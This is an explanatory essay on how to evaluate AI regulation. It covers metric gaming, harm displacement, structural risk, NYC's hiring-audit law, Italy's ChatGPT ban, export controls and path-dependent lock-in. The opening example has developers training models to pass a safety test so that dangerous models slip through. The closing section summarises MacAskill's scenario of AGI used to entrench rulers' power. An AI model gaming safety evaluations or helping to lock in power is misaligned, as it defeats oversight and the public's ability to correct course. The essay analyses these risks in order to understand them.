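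Suppose ten of every hundred new AI models are dangerous, and a safety test catches eight of the ten and passes every safe model. The pass rate is 92%, and two dangerous models reach the public. Developers then train their models on questions like those in the test, and it now catches only two of the ten. The pass rate rises to 98%, and eight dangerous models reach the public. An official who tracks the pass rate would report progress even though the number of dangerous models reaching the public had quadrupled.

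Manheim and Garrabrant stress that metrics fail in several distinct ways, some of which involve no cheating. If a government buys whichever of fifty models scores highest on a noisy test, it will tend to pick one whose score was raised by luck. Keeping the questions secret makes it harder to train for the test but doesn't remove the effect of luck. Repeated testing reduces that effect but gives developers more chances to learn the questions.

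**Predictions can change what they predict.** Kolt and colleagues give the example of algorithms that estimate house prices. Buyers and sellers consult the estimates, which influence sale prices, which then feed into later estimates. Suppose an algorithm values a $400,000 house at $440,000, which is 10% too high. If the estimate leads the buyer and seller to agree on $410,000, the error will appear to be only about 7%.

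Forecasts about AI can also be self-fulfilling. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, compares them to a rumour that a bank is failing, which can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it. A prediction that rival countries will race to build powerful AI could help to start the race. Predictions can also defeat themselves, which makes forecasts harder to score, because a warning that prompts governments to act may look like a false alarm afterwards. Jedlička criticises two well-known scenarios in which AI gradually erodes human control for including only feedbacks that make matters worse and leaving out public opposition, which might slow or reverse the trend. Jedlička's historical examples show that societies sometimes resist a technology, but not whether they would resist AI in time.

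Companies regulated by a law can also shape its later versions. Geels and Schot describe people in an industry as "active rule users and makers". If a testing law costs each AI developer $20 million a year, a company with billions in revenue can easily absorb the expense, while a start-up may have to sell itself to that company. The remaining developers will have built their products around the test and will employ most of the people who understand it, so legislators revising the law will hear mainly from them. Their advice may improve the next version, since they know where the test wastes time or misses a danger. They may also ask for requirements that new competitors can't afford. A cost-benefit analysis that counts only the $20 million per developer omits these effects.

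### When a rule moves the harm elsewhere

A rule can make every regulated company safer and still increase the total harm. Suppose regulated developers account for 80% of AI use and have 2 harmful incidents per 1,000 uses, while unregulated developers account for 20% and have 4. The average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4, or 2.4 per 1,000. A new rule halves the incident rate at regulated developers but makes their products slower or more expensive, so some customers leave.

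| Situation | Use served by regulated developers | Their incident rate | Other developers' rate | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 80% | 2 | 4 | 2.4 |
| No customers leave | 80% | 1 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Some leave | 60% | 1 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Even split | 50% | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

If s is the share of use that regulated developers keep, the rule lowers the average only when

s × 1 + (1 − s) × 4 < 2.4

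which means that s has to be above about 53%. An agency that receives incident reports only from regulated developers would see their rate halve in all three cases, including the one in which the public is worse off.

A weaker rule could do better than this one. If it cut the regulated rate only to 1.5 but let those developers keep 75% of use, the average would be about 2.1, lower than under the stricter rule when regulated developers keep 60%. The other developers might also copy the new safety methods. If that cut their rate from 4 to 3.5, the average after an even split would be 2.25, and the stricter rule would help.

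*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that AI regulation often displaces harm in this way, from regulated companies to less visible ones, but presents no data on how often or how far. The size of the shift matters because, in the example, the rule does more harm than good once more than a third of the regulated developers' use moves, while a smaller shift only reduces the benefit. Agencies could track market shares and incident rates, but showing that the rule caused a change in them is a harder statistical problem.

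### Structural risk

People often divide the dangers of AI into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that both categories focus on the last step in a longer chain of causes. They propose adding a structural perspective, which considers how AI changes the incentives people face and how existing incentives change AI.

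Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railway system before the First World War as a historical example. Some historians think that interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which made war more likely and larger. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. AI might have a similar effect on nuclear weapons by helping one country to track another's missile submarines. A country that feared losing its ability to retaliate would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is.

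There is firmer evidence that incentives shape AI. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Commentators had first blamed the car's vision system, but better vision software would not have removed either pressure.

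A structural explanation implies that the danger would have been much the same with different engineers. The Uber crash alone can't establish that. An investigator would need to know whether rival teams under similar pressure also disabled their brakes, and if they didn't, Uber's management explains more than the market does. The category's boundaries are also loose. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online post, acknowledges that they would be vague if "structural" meant only that structural causes were especially important. In a discussion of the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah commented that the word suggests no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. That would be misleading about the Uber crash, because the pressure explains the engineers' decision but doesn't excuse it.

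The distinction is still useful for choosing a remedy. If every company faces the same pressure, punishing one may achieve little, while a safety requirement that binds all of them removes the advantage of cutting corners. No authority can impose such a requirement on countries. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said he expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from the weapons' speed.

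### What it adds to call AI a complex system

Kolt and colleagues go further and describe AI as a complex system. They quote the economist Herbert Simon's definition of a complex system as one with many parts that interact so that even someone who understands each part can't easily work out how the whole will behave. Standard examples are insect colonies, cities and financial markets. They argue that AI qualifies because it has five properties, but the evidence for these is uneven.

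| Property | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear growth | The computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to 2024 | Measured, although steady exponential growth is easy to extrapolate |
| Sudden new abilities | The language model GPT-3 could learn tasks from a few examples, unlike smaller models of similar design | Observed, but the comparison with freezing water is an analogy |
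| Feedback loops | Models trained on other models' output can get worse | Measured in some circumstances, though such data has also helped to build reasoning models |
| Cascading failures | Power cuts and internet failures can trigger one another | Known from other networks, and mostly a forecast for AI |
| Rare, very large harms | A faulty AI system at a wastewater plant could endanger people and marine life | Hypothetical |

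The analogy with freezing water is weaker than it looks, because nobody knows the equivalent of a freezing point for a new AI ability. Some apparent jumps may also come from the way people score the tests. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model earns credit only if it gets all of them right. As its accuracy on each step rises steadily from 80% to 95%, its score rises from 11% to 60%, which looks like a sudden new ability.

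Many products now rely on the same few foundation models (general-purpose AI models that other companies adapt), so a fault in one model can make many products fail at once. Suppose twenty hospitals each use AI software that has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. The expected number of failures is 0.2 a year whether or not the hospitals share a model. If their systems are independent, the chance that all twenty fail in the same year is practically zero. If they share a model and every failure comes from that model, the chance is 1%. An analysis that multiplies the expected number of failures by a fixed cost gives the same result in both cases, even though patients can go to another hospital when one system fails but not when all twenty do.

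Kolt and colleagues also expect failures to spread further when an AI system has more connections to other systems, and closed systems to pose less severe risks. Researchers could check this against incident records, and this part of the argument would be wrong if failures in closely connected systems spread no further than failures in isolated ones.

Other uses of "complexity" are much harder to test. Paz concedes that people often use it as a rhetorical label for anything difficult or uncertain, and tries to define it more strictly. But Paz also argues that a rule's effects can be out of proportion to its size, that they may take years to appear, and that an apparent success may mean the harm has moved somewhere less visible. Any result of a new AI rule would fit this account, since a fall in incidents could be explained by the harm moving, no change by companies adapting, and a rise by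 the rule backfiring.

Regulators can blame complexity for a rule that failed, and opponents can use it to dismiss a rule that worked. A claim about complexity is testable only if it specifies the feedback, its strength and a date by which its effects should appear. "Regulation displaces harm" lacks all three. A testable version would be "Within two years, this rule will move at least a third of regulated developers' use to companies it doesn't cover", which market data could disprove.

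## Measuring what an AI rule has done

Market data can show that customers left regulated developers after a rule took effect, but not that they left because of it. To estimate what would have happened without the rule, analysts usually track a comparison group of people, companies or places that resemble the regulated ones but are not subject to such a rule.

### What a causal estimate requires

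Suppose a city starts to require audits of hiring software, and complaints about biased software fall from 100 a year to 80. In a similar city with no such law, they fall from 100 to 90. A method called difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first:

(80 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −10

The analyst credits the law with preventing 10 complaints, not 20, because the other 10 would probably have disappeared anyway. The estimate is reliable only if four conditions hold:

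- Without the law, the two cities would have followed the same trend.
- The law has no effect in the second city.
- Both cities record complaints in the same way throughout.
- Enough time has passed, with enough complaints, for a real change to stand out from chance.

Rules on the most capable AI models strain all four, because only a few companies build such models and they sell them worldwide. Suppose a rule covers two developers out of five, and those two improve their safety records more than the other three. There are ten ways to pick two companies from five, so the regulated pair would rank first and second by chance one time in ten. If several governments regulate all five in the same year, there is no comparison group, and nobody can tell which government's rule made the difference. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) has a similar problem in its comparison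 of six governance arrangements, from sentencing software in US courts to AI developers' voluntary commitments. Oversight was under more strain where AI was more capable, but the rules there were also weaker, and six cases can't separate the two explanations.

A rule can also affect the comparison group. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a US government letter required a licence before any foreign person could receive Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. A comparison of foreign and American users would have suggested that the letter had no effect.

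Measurement can fail because the rule changes what people record. Suppose AI developers have 100 harmful incidents in one year and report 20 of them. A new law makes reporting compulsory, and the next year they have 80 incidents and report 60. The number of incidents has fallen by a fifth, but the number reported has tripled.

When disasters are rare, analysts have almost no cases to count. If a testing rule halves the yearly risk of an accident from 1% to 0.5%, a government would need about 600 years without an accident to show with 95% confidence that the risk is now no higher than 0.5%. Analysts can count near misses instead, as aviation regulators do, but they then need to know how often a near miss turns into a disaster, and no one has enough AI cases to estimate that.

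### New York City's hiring law

Rules on everyday software are easier to study. New York City's Local Law 144 covers automated tools that employers use in hiring and promotion, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The law does not ban biased tools, but its supporters hoped that publicity would lead applicants to avoid them and employers to buy fairer ones.

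An evaluator of a rule on AI hiring tools can ask whether employers complied, whether they changed how they hire, and whether fewer applicants suffered discrimination. Compliance is not evidence of less discrimination, since an employer can publish an audit that reveals severe bias and keep using the tool.

*Null Compliance* (2024) is the best-known study of compliance. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites, LinkedIn pages and Indeed pages of 391 employers for audits and notices, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 employers with a posted audit and 13 with a notice, and 11 had both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about retail or warehouse work. About a third of the employers had no New York job advertised at the time, but the share with a posted audit was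 similar among the 267 that did (14 employers).

The law leaves employers to decide whether it covers them, so 18 out of 391 doesn't necessarily mean mass disobedience. It applies if an employer relies only on the software's score, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including a human's conclusion. Two companies can use the same software, yet only one may need an audit. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or is exempt.

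### What 18 audits can and cannot establish

If N is the number of employers, A the number with a posted audit and s the share that the law covers, the compliance rate is

A ÷ (s × N)

The students' search supplies A and N but not s. If the law covers all 391 employers, the compliance rate is 18 ÷ 391, or 4.6%. If it covers only the 18 that posted audits, the rate is 100%. Economists call this partial identification, meaning that the data and assumptions together narrow the answer to a range but not to a single number. A larger sample wouldn't narrow the range. With 1,800 audits among 39,100 employers, it would still run from 4.6% to 100%.

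Even the 4.6% depends on the assumption that every posted audit came from an employer the law covers. Some companies may publish audits out of caution or for their reputation, and one posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool fell outside the law. The next table shows how the range narrows as the analyst adds assumptions.

| Assumption | Compliance among covered employers |
|---|---|
| Any of the 18 audits may have been voluntary | 0% to 100% |
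| All 18 came from covered employers | 4.6% to 100% |
| As above, and the law covers 10% to 50% of the 391 (invented figures) | 9% to 46% |
| As above, but the law covers 3 in 26 | 40% |

The last row uses the employers' replies to emails that Consumer Reports sent on the researchers' behalf. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Taking 3 in 26 as the true share assumes that these companies are typical and that they judged their own position correctly. This gives a single, precise number, but it is the least believable result in the table. Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions that deserve less trust, a trade-off Manski calls "The Law of Decreasing Credibility."

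One company in the survey also said it had stopped using automated hiring tools for New York jobs because of the law, though it still used them elsewhere. Such evidence about conduct is rare. An employer that does this has changed its behaviour more than most, but a count of audits misses it because it posts none.

The state's auditors had access that the students lacked. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the law's first two years and called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had checked 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. One company can have several problems, so this doesn't mean that half of the companies broke the law. DCWP relied on complaints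 to find violations, but when the auditors called the city's hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

### From posted audits to discrimination

The audits report an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If 50% of men and 40% of women advance, the women's ratio is 0.8. US agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, though not as proof of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the audits that the Cornell students found were below 0.8.

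This could mean that the tools are fair, or that employers with bad results kept them private. *Null Compliance* cites interviews in which several auditors described clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Their lawyers had good reason to advise this, because a bad ratio can help a rejected applicant sue, while the city's fines are at most $1,500 a day.

Missing data could also hide discrimination. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and concluded that many of the tools' ratios could fall below 0.8 once applicants of unknown race or sex are counted. Suppose 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women advance, for a ratio of 0.9. Another 400 applicants didn't state their sex, and half of them advanced. The true ratio is 0.64 if the successful half were all men and the rest all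 women, and 1.3, in women's favour, if it was the other way round. Like the 4.6% figure, the audit's 0.9 is only one of a wide range of possible values.

Pooling results across jobs can also hide bias. A tool might advance 20% of men and 40% of women for nursing jobs, and the reverse for engineering jobs. If each group has the same number of applicants, the combined ratio is 1.0, even though one sex advances at half the rate of the other for each job. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) points out that the city's guidance doesn't distinguish between combined ratios and ratios for each position.

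Even perfect audits would only describe the tools in use. To learn whether the law reduced discrimination, researchers would need hiring outcomes from before July 2023 and from similar employers in other cities. If vendors responded to the law by improving their software everywhere, comparing cities would show no effect, however much applicants had gained.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

The effects of a sudden rule in one country are easier to measure. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, then lifted the ban four weeks later after OpenAI responded to them. Programmers in neighbouring countries kept their access, and GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, records the public work of users in every country.

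The economists Kreitmeir and Raschky published the first estimate of the ban's effect on output within weeks, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They reported that output fell by about half for two working days. A year later they replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), where they used more data and found no overall fall in output. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues studied the same ban over four months in *Beyond Code* (2025) and found that it did reduce output.

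| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Two working days on each side, for the main result | Four working days on each side | Eight weeks before, the four-week ban, four weeks after |
| Overall effect of the ban | Software releases down about 50%; other measures unchanged | No significant change in output, though users closed fewer reported issues | Productivity down 6.4% |
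| Less experienced users | Not measured directly | About 10% more likely to be active for two days | Lost the most productivity |

The evidence for the 50% figure was weak from the start. The figure concerns releases of finished software, which only about 2.4% of users made on a given day. The paper's main table has 16 estimates of the ban's effect, covering four measures, two groups of users and two periods, and only this one was statistically significant. With 16 tests at the usual 5% level, about one is likely to be significant by chance even if the ban had no effect.

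The two later studies may both be right. Kreitmeir and Raschky recorded whether a user did anything productive on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues counted all the code changes and new projects. Beginners could have been active on more days in the first week, without misleading answers from a chatbot, and still have finished less work over the month. Measuring over months rather than days catches slower effects but gives unrelated events more time to affect the result.

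All three estimates measure the effects of a ban that did not fully cut off access to AI. Searches for tools that disguise a user's location jumped in Italy within days, and GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant for programmers, remained available. The estimates also concern the ChatGPT of early 2023, so they are a poor guide to the effects of banning today's AI agents, which can complete whole programming tasks.

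The main limitation of these studies is that none measured privacy, although Italy acted to protect personal data. They measured coding because GitHub publishes the records. Manski criticizes economists for choosing questions this way, according to what data is available. Because the best causal evidence on this ban concerns a side effect, it can help to estimate the ban's drawbacks but not whether the benefits outweighed them.

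### Export controls

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and other technology to China, partly to slow China's progress in AI. Researchers have studied how such controls affect Chinese companies, but the studies with the strongest designs cover technology in general rather than AI specifically.

*Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares Chinese firms on and off the Entity List, a register of organisations that usually need a US licence to receive American technology. Using data from 2012 to 2024, it estimates that listing cut firms' revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33%, without making them much more likely to fail. The data don't show whether a listed firm set up a new company to get around the controls. If it moved half its business to a sister company, its own revenue would halve while the group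 lost nothing. Unlisted rivals may also have taken over listed firms' customers, which would make the gap between the two groups larger than the listed firms' actual loss.

The cleanest comparison for innovation comes from an older rule. In 2006 US officials proposed to restrict 77 types of product that China's military might use, but dropped 18 after a review. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the 18 dropped types. After the rule took effect in 2007, the affected firms' imports of the restricted products from the United States fell by almost 90% relative to their earlier average. The firms' research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products filed more than four times as many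 related patents as before.

The 18 products almost made the list, so they are a better comparison than Chinese imports in general. But officials did not choose at random which products to control. They kept controls on those that mattered most to the military, which China may have been most eager to replace anyway. Patents are also an imperfect measure of ability, and a firm may need more research just to replace what it used to buy. Other economists have found that sanctions reduced the number and quality of patents at targeted firms, mainly by cutting them off from American inventors.

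Evidence about AI itself is more recent and weaker. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often developers copied open-source language-model projects to build on them. Around major US policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American developers. Jin and colleagues describe this as an association. China's government was already promoting open-source AI, and Chinese companies were releasing better open models in the same years, so copying might have risen without the US policies.

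The outcome that matters most to US officials, China's total computing power for AI, is hard to observe. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a database that covers only 10% to 20% of it and suggests the controls may have made Chinese owners more secretive. The database's compilers think this secrecy has had little effect on their coverage. But if coverage fell from 20% to 10%, the recorded total would halve even if the real total stayed the same, and the controls would appear to have worked.

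These studies give good evidence that the 2007 rule reduced the trade it targeted and that Chinese firms changed their behavior in response. None of the studies measures whether controls have left China with less dangerous military technology than it would otherwise have.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Because results like these are scarce, researchers disagree about how much evidence a government needs before it regulates AI. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argue that policy should rest on scientific evidence and help produce it. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require more openness from developers, monitor harms after release and protect independent researchers who examine AI models. On this view, a government that regulates without such evidence may impose heavy costs to prevent the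 wrong harm.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply to such calls in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They also want more evidence, and list 15 ways for regulators to gather it, but they warn that a very high standard of evidence leads governments to neglect dangers that are hard to study. They add that the tobacco industry used demands for evidence to delay regulation around 1965, as did the fossil fuel industry around 1985.

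The tobacco case supports only part of this argument. By 1964 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, so cigarette companies were disputing existing evidence. Much of the evidence about a catastrophe caused by AI is missing. The tobacco history is a good reason to ask who gains from a call for more research, but it can't show that a particular restriction on AI would work.

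Casper and his co-authors make a stronger case about the standard of evidence itself. Nobody can measure what a rule does until some government has tried it, so a government that insists on causal proof must wait for another to go first. The effects of leaving AI unregulated have not been measured any better. Those who want strong evidence can answer that a small trial is often possible, and that a rule adopted on a guess may stay in force for years after the guess proves wrong.

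The two sides agree that governments should adopt rules that generate evidence, and Local Law 144 shows how easily such rules fail. It required companies to publish data but created no central register of audits, and Gerchick and colleagues found employers replacing last year's audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers recommend a public register, a standard format and keeping old audits. The city could also have required a short declaration from every employer that uses hiring software but considers itself exempt, which would have provided the missing s in the compliance formula. Applying the law to randomly chosen industries a year before the rest would also have given the city a comparison group.

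Better reporting would help less in evaluating rules against catastrophes. It could show whether developers run the required tests and what they change afterwards, but not how many disasters the rules prevented. A government that required that number before adopting such a rule would therefore never adopt one.

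## Path dependence and lock-in

A government that adopts an AI rule on thin evidence may hope to correct it later. Its ability to do so depends partly on what people build around the rule in the meantime.

Railways show how an early choice can outlive the reasons for it. More than half of the world's railway routes have rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart. According to Puffert's *Path Dependence*, the engineer George Stephenson took this width from the horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle where he had worked, and later railways copied it so that their trains could run on each other's lines. Engineers have mostly preferred a wider track, and none of the early equipment is still in use, but the width persists because new wagons have to fit the old track and new track has to fit the old wagons.

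Path dependence means that later options and outcomes depend on the order of earlier events. Lock-in is a strong form of path dependence, where leaving the current path has become impossible, or too difficult or expensive to be practical. Persistence alone is not evidence of either. Laws against murder last because nearly everyone still wants them, and a factory may keep running an outdated machine only until it wears out.

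Lock-in can also be harmless. The economist Brian Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, everyone joins it, and nobody can safely change sides alone. This lock-in is harmless because the other side would have served the drivers no better.

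Some writers, such as Pierson (2000) in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, reserve "path dependence" for processes in which each step makes another step in the same direction more likely. The broader meaning includes cases without this reinforcement. For example, an organisation that has signed up 40% of its potential members is in a very different position if it has grown from 10% than if it has fallen from 100%.

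### The Pólya urn

Pierson illustrates self-reinforcement with the Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory. The urn starts with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. Red's share of the balls eventually settles near a fixed value, but nobody can predict that value in advance, because every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

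| Draws so far | Balls in the urn | Chance that red ends with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 red, 1 black | 50% |
| One red | 2 red, 1 black | 75% |
| Two red | 3 red, 1 black | 87.5% |
| Three red | 4 red, 1 black | About 94% |

After k red draws in a row, the probability density of red's final share x is (k + 1)x^k. The area under that curve above one-half is

1 − (1/2)^(k+1)

which gives the figures in the table. Later draws matter far less. If the urn has reached 50 balls of each colour, one more red draw raises red's chance of a final majority from 50% to only about 54%.

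Early luck has lasting effects, but one colour seldom comes to dominate the urn. When red has 60% of the balls, it has a 60% chance of being drawn next, so its share stays at 60% on average. The chance that either colour ends with more than 90% of the balls is only one in five.

### Why Arthur's model has a single winner

Arthur's model has stronger feedback. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose, using numbers like those in Puffert's summary, that buyers get a benefit of 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier buyer of the one they choose.

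At first, buyers choose the technology they prefer. But once A leads by more than 20 buyers, even those who prefer B do better with A. Everyone then buys A, because each purchase lengthens its lead. Random swings eventually carry one technology past this threshold, after 441 buyers on average. In the urn, a colour's chance of being drawn rises only in proportion to its share, while here a large enough lead raises the leader's chance to 100%.

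In the model, moving buyers away from A also becomes more expensive as its lead grows. To persuade a buyer who prefers B to choose it, a government would have to offer a subsidy of just over 0.1 when A leads by 21, over 8 when A leads by 100, and over 18 when A leads by 200. A small subsidy that would have changed the outcome early on has no effect later.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that buyers can lock themselves into the worse of two technologies. In Arthur's example, all buyers are alike. Technology A gives 10 to each of its first ten buyers, and the payoff rises by 1 for each further group of ten. Technology B gives 4 to each of its first ten buyers, and the payoff rises by 3 for each further group. The first buyer chooses A because 10 is more than 4. Every later buyer does the same, since A's payoff rises with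 adoption while B's stays at 4. A hundred buyers receive 1,450 in total, but would have received 1,750 if they had all chosen B.

### Is harmful lock-in common?

The economic historian Paul David had made a similar claim in 1985 about the QWERTY keyboard. In his account, schools happened to teach touch-typing on QWERTY first, offices then bought the machines that typists knew, and new typists learned what offices used. The Dvorak keyboard, introduced in the 1930s, was supposedly much faster but never caught on. David named three conditions for this kind of lock-in: parts that have to fit together, benefits that grow with common use, and investments that are hard to undo.

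Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that early choices can have lasting effects but doubt that markets often leave people with an avoidable loss. Some lasting choices do no harm, and others turn out badly although nobody could have known better at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis see a market failure only where people could have recognised a better option and gained on balance by choosing it. They call this third-degree path dependence, and in 1995 they found no convincing documented case of it.

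They also explain why such cases should be rare. In Arthur's example, an owner of technology B can pay the first twenty buyers a total of about 90 to choose it. The next ten need no payment. The last seventy together gain up to 840 more from B than from starting again with A, so the owner can charge them enough to make a profit. The worse technology wins only if nobody who understands the payoffs can do this.

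The history of video recorders fits their argument. Sony launched Betamax in 1975, two years before the rival VHS system reached American shops. Buyers preferred VHS, whose tapes recorded for longer, and it was outselling Betamax within months despite Betamax's two-year lead. Their work on QWERTY also weakened David's case. The tests that showed a dramatic advantage for Dvorak were unreliable, and the studies they preferred found an advantage of 2% to 6%, too little to justify retraining typists. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates the advantage at closer to 10%.

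Puffert replies that path dependence matters most when people can't foresee the payoffs, which is common with new technology. His best example is Britain's coal wagons, which were too small by the early twentieth century. A later study estimated that replacing them would have cut the railways' operating costs for this traffic by about 56% and earned society a return of about 24%. But mines and other firms owned many of the wagons, and the law obliged railways to carry them or compensate the owners. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone. The small wagons stayed in use until the government nationalised the coal mines and the railways after the Second World War.

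Even this may not meet Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, because the study did not estimate what it would have cost to change the ownership rules sooner. Their standard suits a government deciding what to do now, since a fix that costs more than it saves isn't worth making. It is a poor test of past cases, because whenever a bad arrangement survives, they can answer that changing it must have cost too much.

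### Increasing returns in politics

The remedies that Liebowitz and Margolis describe depend on owners and investors who profit from a better choice, but Pierson points out that nobody can patent a better political institution or raise venture capital to build one. Arthur identified four sources of increasing returns in technology, and all four can apply to laws. The table applies them to the invented testing rule.

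| Source | How it could entrench the testing rule |
|---|---|
| Set-up costs | The regulator has already built laboratories and hired staff, so one more test costs little |
| Learning | Officials and developers become skilled at the tests they use |
| Coordination | Other countries accept the same tests, so a developer has to pass only once |
| Expectations | Companies prepare for the tests they think will become standard |

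Pierson adds that people in authority can change the rules to strengthen their own position, a source of lock-in that markets lack. He also thinks mistakes are harder to correct in politics. A firm that chooses badly loses money and may lose its customers to a rival, but a failing agency seldom has a rival, and people may disagree for years about whether it is failing. Politicians also have short time horizons, and the rules of most legislatures favor keeping existing laws.

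His evidence supports persistence more strongly than lock-in. He cites a study of 58 American voluntary associations that had each enrolled more than 1% of the population. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least five decades. These organisations lasted, but perhaps only because their members continued to value them. Still, the critics claim less about politics than about markets. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) confine their finding to private markets and write, "In nonmarket contexts less is known."

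### What would show lock-in in an AI case

To show that a country or company is locked into an AI system or rule, an analyst would need evidence of three things:

- Another option was realistic at the start, and timing or chance helped to decide between them.
- The cost of switching has risen since then, through a feedback that the analyst can identify and measure.
- People who would choose the alternative if they were starting afresh are staying because of that cost.

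Suppose a hospital could have changed its AI supplier for €200,000 in the first year. By the fifth year, switching would cost €3 million because other software depends on the supplier's product and staff have only been trained to use that one. A rival's product would save the hospital €400,000 a year for five years, or €2 million in total. Switching in the first year would have saved more than it cost, but now it would not, so the hospital is locked in. If switching still cost €200,000 and the hospital stayed with its supplier, the reason would be something other than lock-in, such as habit or satisfaction with the product.

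The same figures show why harm requires separate evidence. Staying is now cheaper, although the hospital would have been better off choosing the rival at the start. To call the original choice an avoidable mistake, an investigator would have to show that someone could have predicted the rival's advantage.

Infrastructure and suppliers become locked in because equipment, software and skills have to fit together. Puffert describes an argument that this happened with nuclear power. In the Cold War, the United States wanted to demonstrate a peaceful use of nuclear energy quickly, so it adapted a reactor designed for submarines. Engineers then gained so much experience with that design that it remained the sensible choice, even though others might have become better with equal development. A government racing to build AI data centres could make the same kind of commitment. Jedlička notes that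 a few large corporations control leading AI research, with support from banks and government agencies. This concentration could result from lock-in or from these companies having the best products, and only data on switching costs would distinguish the two.

Evidence of one kind of lock-in is not evidence of another, because different things prevent change in each case. The obstacles to changing institutions and rules are staff, procedures, organised interests and the votes needed to pass a new law. Values or power are locked in when whoever is in control doesn't want to change course and nobody else can make them. A country could be unable to leave its AI supplier but still able to repeal its AI law quickly.

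### MacAskill's argument about values and power

The philosopher William MacAskill discusses AI and lock-in in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI. He counts a feature of society as locked in once an event has greatly reduced the uncertainty about how that feature will turn out in the long run. By this definition, a dictator's rule can be locked in even if he could give up power tomorrow, as long as he never will.

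1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, will probably arrive this century and greatly speed up technological change.
2. Until now, no group has been able to fix the future, because rulers die, their successors think differently, and inventions, disasters and rivals upset their plans.
3. Advanced AI could remove most of these causes of change.
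4. People with power usually try to keep it.
5. A group that secures its power for a short time can use that time to secure it for longer.
6. Events in our lifetimes are therefore reasonably likely to influence, for a very long time, who holds power and what values they act on.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. MacAskill imagines rulers who train an AGI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of law enforcement and the military, and store copies of the original in several places. Later versions could be checked against the original, which he compares to a Supreme Court that can ask James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what they meant. Rulers might also live indefinitely, or design AI citizens who never want to rebel. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he estimates a chance of over one in three that an intelligence explosion, in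 which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, starts within ten years.

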